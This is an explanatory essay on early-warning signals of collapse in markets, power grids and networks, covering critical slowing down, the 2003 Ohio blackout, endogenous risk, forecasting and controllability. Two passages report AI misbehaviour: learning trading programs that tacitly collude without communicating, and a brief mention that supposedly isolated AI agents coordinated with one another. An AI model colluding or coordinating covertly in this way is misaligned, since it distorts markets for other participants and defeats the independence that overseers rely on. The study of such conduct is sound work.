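The correlation between successive measurements, called the autocorrelation, equals a. An observer can therefore estimate a from the system's recent record and watch whether a rises, without knowing how the system works.

Rising variance alone is ambiguous. If a stays at 0.5 and the shocks double in size, the variance rises to 5.33 s², almost the same as if a had risen to 0.9 with the shocks unchanged. Only the autocorrelation distinguishes a system that is losing its ability to recover from one that is receiving larger shocks.

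Estimating *a* takes many measurements, so the system has to approach the tipping point slowly compared with its recovery. With a hundred measurements and a true value of 0.5, estimates are typically off by almost 0.1 in either direction. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) puts the passage from a secure state to collapse in the Iberian blackout at about 78 seconds. The slower of the two oscillations that morning took five seconds per swing, so about fifteen swings would have fit in that time.

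### Collapses that give no such warning

A large enough shock can push a system into collapse even when it is far from a tipping point. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) point out that the data leading up to such a collapse should show no change. They also simulated a market in which traders copy one another's optimism or pessimism. Random fluctuations of constant strength sometimes make this market crash. Across 5,000 runs, neither variance nor autocorrelation rose consistently before a crash.

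An abrupt change in the rules gives no warning either. Suppose the designer of program B lowers its selling threshold from 3% to 1% overnight. The market is much more fragile the next morning, but its record of past prices hasn't changed.

Fixed thresholds weaken the method more generally, because it assumes that a system's response to small disturbances shows how it would respond to large ones. Programs A and B ignore any fall of less than 1%, so the market recovers from a dip of 0.5% in the same way whether or not they are running. Relays that disconnect power plants at a set voltage likewise have no effect until the voltage reaches that level. Computer overloads are a partial exception, because a queue drains more slowly as the load approaches capacity, well before the retries begin.

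Even a gradual approach to a tipping point can give no visible warning if people monitor the wrong variable. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed this in simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. A system can recover slowly from some combinations of disturbances and quickly from others, so a measurement that barely registers the slow recoveries will look normal. Choosing the right measurement requires detailed knowledge of the approaching collapse, and they note that people often get this knowledge only afterwards.

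A different kind of indicator would have been similarly misleading in Spain. The line switching that damped the oscillations also raised the voltage. Anyone judging the grid's health by the damping would have seen improvement while the more serious danger, high voltage, was growing.

### Tests on markets

Guttal and colleagues tested the theory on the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For each crash they took about four years of daily prices, ending at the market's peak, and removed the long-term trend. They then calculated variance and autocorrelation over a moving window of 500 trading days and measured how steadily each had risen during the final year.

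Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed little or no trend. The S&P 500, the Nasdaq and the main German and British indices gave broadly similar results for the crashes tested. The researchers concluded that these markets weren't approaching a tipping point. More likely, the shocks grew until one was large enough to cause a crash. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* takes the opposite view and looks for warnings in the changing network of connections within the market.

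Guttal and colleagues also searched 115 years of the Dow for every period in which variance rose as steadily as it had before the crashes. They found sixteen, of which nine came before a recorded crisis and seven were false alarms. Every major crash had a signal before it. There are several reasons to treat these results with caution.

- By the dates they list, the signals began anywhere from two months to more than four years before the crisis, so they are a poor guide to timing.
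- The sixteen signals lasted about 22 years in total, or roughly a fifth of the whole period.
- One of the nine successes is a 1983 crisis in Israel, which seems a stretch for a signal in American share prices.
- The result depends on the measure. Volatility, the variance of daily returns, did not rise consistently before the 2000 crash in the Dow.

The signals still beat chance if the list of crises is fair. It has eight separate crises, and a signal that was on a fifth of the time would have coincided with one or two of them by luck. But the researchers matched each signal to the nearest recorded crisis, which gave them some freedom in what to count as a success.

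These tests concern crashes that develop over weeks or months, and the study doesn't help with flash crashes. The last of the sixteen signals ended in July 2009, ten months before the flash crash. This isn't a failure of the theory, because daily prices could hardly have warned of an event that lasted minutes.

### Tests on power grids

The theory is more likely to work on power grids, where the physics is well understood and instruments can take many readings a second. A synchrophasor measures voltage and current at one point on the grid and stamps each reading with a precise time. *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth, 2012) looks for critical slowing down in such readings, using simulated grids and records of the blackout that hit western North America on 10 August 1996. It presents the results as evidence that measurements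 alone can help estimate how close a grid is to instability.

That is encouraging, but a single blackout can't show how often the same pattern appears on days when nothing goes wrong. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Early Indicators of Critical Transitions in Power Systems From Autocorrelation Functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2014), found that variance and autocorrelation often rise before a transition. In some cases the rise is strong enough to be useful, but in others it comes too late. Variance in voltage was a fairly consistent sign of voltage collapse, in which voltage falls too low, but this may not hold for an overvoltage collapse like the Iberian one.

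### The error of studying only collapses

Most research on warning signals looks back through the records of systems known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, 2012) explains that this approach confuses how often a signal appears before a collapse with how often a collapse follows a signal. In court, the fallacy is to mistake the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

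Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the ones that had collapsed by chance. The usual indicators gave an elevated rate of false positives in this group. A stable system usually needs a run of shocks in the same direction to collapse by chance, and such a run looks like slow recovery in the autocorrelation. Selecting the systems that collapsed therefore also selects records that seem to contain a warning.

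Laboratory experiments with many copies of the same system avoid the problem. Researchers with only historical data can search the whole record, including quiet years, as Guttal's group did. Even then, a signal may mean nothing in a particular system. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transitions. Even for lakes, which are among the standard examples in this field, the signals are of limited use, as O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reported in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

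### Two indicators built for fast markets

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara designed the VPIN indicator ("volume-synchronised probability of informed trading") for the kind of trading that produced the flash crash. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, estimates how much of each bucket buyers and sellers each started, and averages the imbalance over recent buckets. If sellers started 650 of the 1,000 trades in a bucket and buyers 350, the imbalance is 300 out of 1,000, or 0.3. A high average means that market makers keep trading against people who may know something they don't, so the market makers may soon withdraw. Easley and his co-authors reported that VPIN reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini shortly before the crash.

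Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. In their calculations, VPIN reached its record after the crash, not before, and predicted short-term volatility poorly. They attributed most of its apparent success to a mechanical link with trading volume. An early version of the method counted all the trades in a minute as purchases or all as sales, depending on how the price moved. When trading is heavy, a single minute can fill a whole bucket, which then looks completely one-sided even if buying and selling were balanced. The two sides went on to argue about how to classify trades. If that choice can move the peak from before the crash to after it, an exchange would be unwise to rely on VPIN alone.

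The other indicator measures how much market activity is a reaction to earlier activity. Suppose each price change directly causes n further changes on average. One change prompted by outside news then leads to a total of 1/(1 − n) changes, including itself. That is 1.4 changes if n is 0.3, 3.3 if n is 0.7, and 10 if n is 0.9. At n = 1 the reaction never dies out. n is also the share of all changes that earlier changes caused.

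Filimonov and Sornette (2012) estimated that n in the E-mini had risen from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007. They also found that the market reached the critical level slightly before and during the fall on 6 May 2010. If that held for other crashes, an exchange could use n to gauge how close the market was to a runaway reaction.

Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud studied the same contract in 2013 and found n close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. The results differ mainly because the two studies made different assumptions about how long a price change can go on causing others. Filimonov and Sornette originally assumed a short memory, so their estimates counted slow reactions as news from outside. With a long memory, nearly every price change counts as a reaction to an earlier one. If n is always close to 1, it is useless as a warning, even if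 it describes the market correctly.

Filimonov and Sornette replied that long-memory estimates are biased upwards. They generated random events that did not influence each other but whose average rate occasionally changed, and the method still gave a value near 1. Both criticisms seem right. A change in the news and a reaction to earlier trading can leave much the same pattern in the data, so the timing of price changes alone may not distinguish them.

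### Detectors that learn from examples

Machine-learning detectors are meant to find warning patterns that nobody has specified in advance. Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated systems approaching various kinds of tipping point, and reported in 2021 that it generally outperformed variance and autocorrelation. They tested it partly on real records of ancient climates, oxygen loss in the Mediterranean, and a laboratory device that starts to vibrate violently. The network hadn't seen these records during training, and they came from systems quite unlike the simulated ones.

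In a 2025 paper, Zhiqin Ma, Chunhua Zeng, Yi-Cheng Zhang and Bury trained a detector on artificial variations of a system's own past transitions, so it doesn't have to assume a particular kind of tipping point. They report that it outperformed variance and autocorrelation on data from geology, climate science, sociology and cardiology. The method needs a history of similar collapses, which an exchange or a grid operator may not have, and every software update or new relay setting makes the old examples less relevant.

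Neither set of tests included a flash crash or a blackout. Researchers also chose the real records because they contained a transition, so good performance on them doesn't show how often the detector would raise an alarm in an ordinary year. A more convincing test would be to fix the detector's settings, run it on a live market or grid for several years, and publish every alarm as it occurs.

### Rare events and false alarms

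Farazmand and Sapsis (2018) write in *Extreme Events* that a reliable indicator must have low rates of both false alarms and missed events. For rare collapses, both rates must be very low.

As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous periods and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. One period in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 periods:

- 100 are dangerous, and the detector raises an alarm in 90 of them.
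- 99,900 are safe, and it raises an alarm in 4,995 of them.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, or about 1.8%. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Real flash crashes are much rarer than one dangerous minute in 1,000. An American trading day has 390 minutes, so that rate would mean a crash roughly every two and a half trading days. If there were one dangerous minute a year, the same detector would give nearly twenty false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 5,500 would be true. Traders would also change their behaviour once they saw an alarm, which could make the detector's record better or worse.

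A detector like this can still be useful if the response is cheap. In the original illustration, the probability of danger rises from 0.1% to 1.8% after an alarm. If responding costs $1 million and reliably prevents the collapse, it is worthwhile if a collapse would cost more than about $57 million. Starting an extra power plant to control voltage on a risky morning could meet that test, but closing a stock exchange for the day almost certainly would not.

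## What participants inside the system can see

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio power company's control room stopped working, and the staff worked for almost an hour and a half as if it were still running. The blackout that followed affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

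### The control room in Ohio

The company was FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. A regional coordinator called MISO was supposed to monitor that grid and warn FirstEnergy of trouble. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid to the south, which another coordinator, PJM, monitored. The table is based on the Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
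|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are low but within limits | The alarm software stalls without any notice |
| 14:54 | | The backup server fails, and screens take up to 59 seconds to refresh |
| 15:05 | A 345 kV line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A second 345 kV line does the same | No alarm |
| 15:39 | Smaller lines begin to fail | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third 345 kV line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
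| 15:42 | More of the smaller lines fail | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 15:45 | | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth 345 kV line disconnects, overloaded, and the cascade begins | FirstEnergy has still not declared an emergency |

None of the first three lines to fail was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of that rating. They failed because FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. Investigators calculated that just before 15:05 the grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 pieces of equipment. After the first line failed, some further losses would have overloaded other lines. Industry rules required FirstEnergy to correct this within thirty minutes, but the company didn't know that the thirty minutes had started.

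The alarm program had stalled on a single event, and new data piled up behind it until its memory overflowed. When the main server failed at 14:41, the backup took over the program, still stalled, and failed thirteen minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their checks showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later.

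Meanwhile, other people kept phoning FirstEnergy's operators. AEP called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected and come back. The operators saw nothing on their screens and did not pursue it. Later calls came from MISO, PJM and a nuclear plant with voltage spikes at its generator. One operator thought the trouble must be "somebody else's problem". This is roughly what Perrow would have expected, although these operators had an unusually good reason for their mistake, since their own equipment appeared to show no problem.

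The Task Force named "inadequate situational awareness" at FirstEnergy as one of four groups of causes. The others were overgrown trees, the company's poor understanding of how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was, and weak support from the regional coordinators.

### What observability requires

A system is observable if its operator can work out its state from the available measurements. Suppose three lines meet at a substation with no customers of its own. Meters show 300 MW flowing in on the first line and 200 MW flowing out on the second. The third line has no meter, but it must be carrying 100 MW out, so the flows are observable. If the second meter breaks, they aren't, because many combinations of flows on the second and third lines would fit the remaining reading. A meter on every line is more than the operator needs to work out the flows, but it would expose a bad reading,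 because the flows would no longer add up.

Grid operators use a program called a state estimator to do this for thousands of lines. It combines the readings with a model of which lines are in service, and operators use the result to calculate what would happen if another line failed. MISO's state estimator went wrong at about 12:15 because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the program's automatic run, which happened every five minutes, while he corrected the model, then went to lunch without switching it back on. By the time MISO discovered this, at about 14:40, a different line had disconnected in southern Ohio. The model still counted that line as working, so the readings didn't fit and the program couldn't find a solution. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service. The tools were fully back at 16:04,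 two minutes before the cascade.

FirstEnergy had a different problem. Its meters worked, and its computers kept sending accurate readings to MISO and AEP all afternoon, so its grid was probably observable throughout in the engineering sense. The company also had a program for calculating the effect of further line losses, which was likely running, but nobody consulted it. Without alarms, the operators would have had to search through many screens of readings by hand, and they didn't know they needed to.

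I think the silence of the alarms mattered more than the missing information. The absence of an alarm at 15:05 could mean that the grid was fine or that the alarm program had failed, and FirstEnergy had no measurement that distinguished the two. An operator needs to observe the monitoring equipment as well as the grid. With a separate program that checked the alarm software every minute and sounded an alert when it got no reply, the staff would have known at about 14:15 to start reading the screens themselves.

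The rest of the information was spread across the four organisations. MISO received signals that circuit breakers had opened on the first line, but its software did not link the breakers to the line, and MISO discovered the loss only that evening. AEP and PJM spotted the overload on the third line and were discussing how to relieve it, unaware that the second line was already out of service. The four organisations also disagreed on what counted as an overload. FirstEnergy rated the fourth line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of how much power it could carry, while the other three used an emergency limit of 1,076. When PJM phoned at 15:56 to say that the line was over its limit, FirstEnergy could not confirm it.

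Seeing the danger sooner would have helped only if someone was prepared to cut off customers. The Task Force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the cascade. Its report isn't quite consistent about the deadline. One passage says that 15:46 may already have been too late, and another suggests that this would have worked at any time before the fourth line disconnected. If the later deadline is right, the staff had about twenty minutes left when they realized they were in trouble, and they had never trained for this kind of emergency on a simulator.

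The Ohio failure is fairly weak evidence that insiders can't see what is happening in a large system, because the measurements existed and better tools would have let people use them. The flash crash was harder to see from inside because the missing information was in the private rules of hundreds of firms. Seeing what is happening is harder still when what each participant does depends on what everyone else is about to do.

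### Limits that are safe only when few people use them

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) calls a risk endogenous when the system itself generates or amplifies the shocks. It begins with the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that opened in June 2000 and swayed so violently that its owners had to close it for over eighteen months. Its engineers had apparently assumed that people walk independently, which would make it extremely unlikely for a thousand people to step left at the same moment. But when a bridge moves, everyone on it shifts their weight together to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further. Tests after the closure showed that the sway barely grew until 156 people were on the bridge, and that ten more made it much worse.

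Banks can start to act alike in the same way. Many of them limit the amount they could lose on a bad day, an approach known as value at risk. Suppose a bank with a limit of $50 million holds $1,000 million of shares and estimates that a bad day would cost 5% of its holdings, which puts it exactly at its limit. Then outside news makes prices more volatile, and the estimate rises to 6%. The bank can now hold only $833 million of shares, so it sells $167 million. If it is the only bank with such a rule, the sale barely affects prices, and the bank is safer than before.

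Now suppose twenty identical banks follow the same rule. Together they sell $3.3 billion. That pushes prices down and makes them jumpier, and the estimate goes to 7%. Each bank can now hold only $714 million, so they sell another $2.4 billion between them. Every bank has followed a sensible rule correctly, and the rule has become the sustaining loop. (I have ignored the fall in the value of the shares they keep, which would reduce the sales somewhat but add to the losses.)

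None of the banks could learn this from its own records. Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk management to roulette, where a gambler can study past spins because the bets don't affect the wheel. They think markets in a crisis are closer to poker. Treating price movements as if they came from outside the market does little harm in quiet times, so a bank's model can work well for years before it fails. A 2024 Models and Risk column similarly argues that banks normally pursue profit but switch to survival in a crisis, so data from normal times show very little about how they will then behave.

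The 1987 stock market crash is one of Danielsson and Shin's main cases. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a set of rules for capping losses by selling shares as prices fell. Funds worth around $100 billion, or about 3% of the market, followed formal programs of this kind. Shares fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The rules called for sales of about $12 billion, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend before Monday's crash.

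A bank studying old prices would have had no warning. But I think someone who had known the funds' rules and holdings on Sunday could have usefully forecast the failure's course by working out that some $8 billion of sales was still to come. The same knowledge would have helped to prevent the failure, though no single fund could have used it that way, since a fund that ignored its own rule would just have been left holding falling shares. A regulator can change the rule for everyone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British authorities suspended for several weeks a solvency test that could have forced life insurers to sell shares into a falling market.

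### Whether a public forecast can come true

If the exchange does the calculation and publishes the forecast, people will act on it and change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that accurate public forecasts of social events are still possible, because a forecaster who knows how people will respond can allow for the response. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year for elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

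Here is a version with one variable. If nobody publishes anything, share prices will fall by 2% today. If the exchange publishes a forecast of f%, nervous investors sell, and this adds half of f to the fall:

actual fall = 2 + 0.5f

If the exchange publishes its private estimate of 2%, prices fall by 3%, and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 3%, they fall by 3.5%. But if it publishes 4%, they fall by 4%. A forecast that matches the outcome after participants respond to it is called a fixed point.

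A correct forecast exists not only for that formula but for any continuous one, meaning one where a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Let R(f) be the actual fall that follows a forecast of f, where both lie between 0 and 100%. The actual fall can't be below 0 or above 100%, so R(f) − f is zero or higher at f = 0 and zero or lower at f = 100. Because R is continuous, R(f) − f must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 100%, and that forecast is correct.

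Automated systems often jump because their rules have thresholds. Suppose prices will fall by 8% if firms leave their selling programs on, and by 2% if they switch them off. Every firm switches its program off when the published forecast is a fall of 5% or more.

- If the exchange forecasts anything below 5%, the programs stay on and prices fall by 8%.
- If it forecasts 5% or more, the programs go off and prices fall by 2%.

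No forecast is correct. The exchange could know everything about the market and every firm's rule, and it still couldn't publish a true number.

Suppose instead that firms *sell* when the forecast reaches 5%, so that the price drop jumps up from 2% after a low forecast to 8% after a high one. Forecasts of 2% and 8% are then both correct, and the exchange determines which drop happens by choosing which forecast to publish. In this one-variable setting, only a downward jump can remove the last fixed point. But a downward jump is what we would want from a warning, because it means people responded by making the crash smaller. An exchange that scored its warnings only on accuracy would end up discarding those that reduced the damage.

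The problem mostly disappears when firms have different thresholds. Suppose a hundred firms have thresholds spread evenly from 3% to 7%, and each one that switches off reduces the fall by 0.06 percentage points. A forecast of 5% leads about half of them to switch off, and prices fall by about 5%, so the forecast is right to within the effect of a single firm. The firms' small steps become one big jump only when they all use the same threshold. This is close to Danielsson and Shin's complaint about risk limits, and it suggests that similar rules make a market easier to destabilize and harder to forecast publicly.

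All of this assumes that the forecaster knows R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct forecast can exist, but not that an exchange could find it in time to use it during a market disruption. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty, because a large firm that trades on a private forecast moves the price, and other programs respond. If the programs learn, R also changes as they gain experience.

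### Programs that learn to trade cautiously

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, records the reward from each and gradually favours the better ones. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines what happens when several such programs trade in the same market. It starts with a theoretical model in which speculators have private information about an asset's value, then replaces the speculators with learning programs. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the set-up as an endlessly repeated trading game, with results taken after the programs' learning has stabilised. The programs earned more than competition should have allowed, although they had no agreement, did not communicate and were not designed to collude.

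A simplified example with invented numbers shows why caution is profitable. Two speculators both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every thousand shares either of them buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
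| 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive result, because neither speculator can earn more by changing only its own order. Both earn more in the second row, but each could then earn still more by buying extra, as A does in the third.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in an earlier version of the paper, describe two ways in which learning programs can stay in the second row. One is the threat of punishment. If the price rises by more than $6, B can infer that A bought too much and go back to buying 4,000 in later rounds. A gains $2,250 once, then loses $2,000 in every round of punishment. The programs don't need to communicate, because B can detect A's extra buying from the price.

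The other route is biased learning. Say a program buys aggressively and loses money because of a random price movement. It lowers its estimate of that strategy and rarely tries it again, so it gets too few new results to correct the estimate. After a lucky gain, it keeps using the strategy, and later results correct the overestimate. Programs that share a learning method can share this bias, and they all come to trade less aggressively.

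In a 2025 opinion column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown objects that "collusion" is the wrong word when there is no agreement or intent. That is a reasonable legal point, but it matters much less for prediction. The price in the second row reveals half of what the speculators know, compared with two thirds in the first. Dou and colleagues report that this behaviour makes prices less efficient. Their simulations don't show that it makes crashes more likely, and because the results come from programs that have finished learning, we can infer little from them about how such programs would behave in conditions they had never encountered.

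Testing one of these programs alone would not reveal collusion, for the same reason that testing program A alone would not have revealed the crash. Designers can't assume that separate programs will act independently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another.

### Language models as traders

Language models might copy the crowd, since they are trained on human writing. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this at the Federal Reserve by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. They used two versions of Claude, one model from Meta and one from Amazon.

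In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, and each can buy, sell or do nothing. Before acting, each trader sees what the earlier traders did and gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The price begins at 50 and moves with every trade.

Suppose the first trader gets a good clue and buys, raising the price to 70. If the second trader gets a bad clue, the two clues cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the trader should sell. If the second clue is good, the asset is worth about 84 on average, so the trader should buy. Because the price already reflects the first trader's clue, the second trader always does best by following their own. Anyone who buys on a bad clue because others are buying is herding, and the price stops reflecting new information.

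In this version the models followed their own clues fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. Including decisions in which they followed one clue and did not trade on the other raises the figures to 90% and 65%. The professionals traded against their clues in 3.4% of decisions, and the models never did. Across versions of the experiment, the models ignored their clues and took a fixed action in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the models ignored a clue and traded, they usually went against the crowd.

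Herding is sometimes the right choice. In a second version, the price moves slowly because whoever sets it thinks there is probably no news. By the paper's formulas, two purchases raise the price only to about 58, but a trader who knows there is news should then value the asset at about 69, even with a bad clue, and so should buy. The models tended to rely too heavily on their own clues in such cases, and still herded too little even when told that herding was optimal.

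Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of these models could mean fewer bubbles. I'm cautious about that, mainly because each trader in the experiment gets an independent clue. The chance that all eight clues are wrong is therefore 0.3 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 15,000. If eight firms use the same model to interpret the same news, they may in effect share one clue, which has a 30% chance of being wrong. They would all sell together, even though none of them would be herding by the experiment's definition. Hansen and Lee explicitly set this kind of similarity aside.

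One of their variations shows how a shared mistake could arise. When red marked the good clue and green the bad one, the models gave very few rational answers. The colours might confuse a person too, but thousands of copies of a model would probably make the same mistake at the same moment. Another Federal Reserve staff paper, reported in Investment Executive, found that language models make simple economic choices much as people do, and that their behaviour is easy to alter.

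Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether language models steady prices. Hansen and Lee describe a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues in which models traded an asset with known expected dividends and kept its price near its calculated value. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers each have a private limit and post offers until they find a match. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people in such auctions usually settle near the competitive price. The models converged on that price less well than people did. The results may differ because the models in Henning's study could calculate the right price from what they knew, while traders in a double auction have to discover it through each other's offers. If so, the double auction result is more worrying, since no participant in a real market knows everyone's limits.

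Official bodies mostly worry that AI could make firms behave too similarly. The Financial Stability Board, whose members include central banks and finance ministries, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and their trades more correlated. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. The Federal Reserve has published the more hopeful herding results, but as staff research with a notice that the conclusions are the authors' own.

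There is still little evidence for the official worry. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, calls the risks from correlated signals "mechanistically plausible", and the evidence doesn't yet support a much stronger claim. Hansen and Lee's models were all available by early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A better test would give many copies of a current model the same news and the same loss limit, in a market where their own sales move the price, and compare the result with a market of mixed models and people. If the copies didn't sell together more than the mixed group did, I would worry much less about similarity.

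## Steering a system with small interventions

Someone inside the system who sees trouble coming can usually act on only a small part of it. A trading firm can change its own orders. A grid operator can switch lines and start power stations, but it can't reset a relay inside someone else's plant. Control theorists have worked out when influence over a few parts is enough, in principle, to direct all the others, but doing so in practice is much harder.

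### Which parts an input can reach

Suppose a system is a chain of two nodes, such as two machines. At each step, node 1 takes whatever value the controller feeds it, and node 2 takes the value node 1 had one step earlier. To finish with 5 in node 1 and 3 in node 2, the controller feeds in 3 and then 5. An input at node 1 can therefore control both nodes, while an input at node 2 controls only node 2, because node 2 does not affect node 1.

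Rudolf Kalman's rank condition is the general version of this test. It applies to linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles every response:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x lists the state of every node, A describes how the nodes affect one another, u is the input, and B describes where the input enters. B also gives the input's immediate effect, AB its effect one step later, and A²B its effect two steps later. A system of n nodes is controllable exactly when B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B contain n independent directions, meaning that none of the n is a combination of the others. For the chain:

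- With the input at node 1, B = (1, 0) and AB = (0, 1). These are two independent directions, so the system is controllable.
- With the input at node 2, B = (0, 1) and AB = (0, 0). There is only one direction, so it isn't.

The condition has the same form for systems that change continuously.

Nobody knows every number in A for a real network. In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási published a method that uses only the pattern of links to find the smallest set of nodes that need their own input, called driver nodes. Menichetti (2014), in *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree and Out-Degree Nodes*, calls the result the Minimum Input Theorem. The method selects as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. The driver nodes are the nodes that no selected link points to.

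Suppose node 1 feeds both node 2 and node 3. Both links start at node 1, so only one can be selected, say the link to node 2. Nodes 1 and 3 then need their own inputs, because nodes 2 and 3 always receive the same signal from node 1 and one input can't set them separately.

According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), Liu and his colleagues found that sparse, uneven networks need the most driver nodes, and that these tend not to be the hubs, the nodes with the most links. The three-node example suggests that this is because a hub sends the same signal to all the nodes it reaches.

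### What control with few inputs costs

The number of driver nodes depends on how each node is assumed to behave on its own. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) point out that Liu's calculation normally assumes a node changes only when another node acts on it. Most real components drift back towards normal by themselves, at different rates.

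Suppose node 2 keeps half of its previous value at each step and node 3 keeps a fifth. One input at node 1 can now control all three nodes. To raise node 2 by 1 and leave node 3 unchanged, the controller feeds in 3.3 and then −0.7. The first input raises both nodes equally, but node 3 loses its share faster, and the second input cancels what node 3 has left. Cowan and colleagues prove that, with almost any such rates, a single input signal can control any network, though it may have to connect to several nodes. But they call this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and argue that how close a system is to being uncontrollable matters more.

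The same three nodes show what "close" means. The table gives the inputs needed to raise node 2 by 1 and leave node 3 at zero. Control theorists usually measure effort as the sum of the squared inputs, which they call energy.

| Node 2 keeps | Node 3 keeps | First input | Second input | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 3.3 | −0.7 | 12 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | −4 | 116 |
| 50% | 49% | 100 | −49 | 12,401 |

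All three systems pass Kalman's test. In the last one, both nodes rise to 100 before reaching a change of 1. The controller also needs very accurate numbers. If node 2 actually keeps 51%, it ends at 2 instead of 1.

The same problem is worse in larger networks. Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, calculated the energy needed to steer a network through a single node. An insider facing a cascade has very little time, and when time is short, halving it doubles the energy needed for the easiest change. In their 20-node example, the energy for the hardest change rose roughly with the 36th power of 1/time, so halving the time would multiply that energy by about 70 billion.

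*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) considers stable networks whose links work equally in both directions. The energy needed to steer such a network grows exponentially with its size if the number of controlled nodes stays fixed. If the controller has a fixed fraction of the nodes, the energy in some networks doesn't grow at all.

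In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) tested whether a computer could calculate the inputs needed to bring a network to a target state. They generated random linear networks, including some of 100 nodes with about ten links each. In theory, one input was enough to control each network. With ordinary computer arithmetic, which carries about sixteen digits, the calculated inputs almost never reached the target when the controller drove fewer than about a fifth of the nodes, and almost always did when it drove more. Carrying more digits would help only slightly in a large network. Choosing the most or least connected nodes to drive also made almost no difference.

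These results concern steering every node from any state to any other, which few insiders want to do. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) found that the energy required falls exponentially as the number of nodes to be steered decreases. A network with few driver nodes can still be hard to steer, but a more modest rescue may be possible even when full control would take a great deal of energy.

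### Why linear results say little about a collapse

A linear system can't have two separate stable states, as a cloud service does when it can either work normally or stay stuck in a retry storm. Rules with thresholds, like those of programs A and B, aren't linear either.

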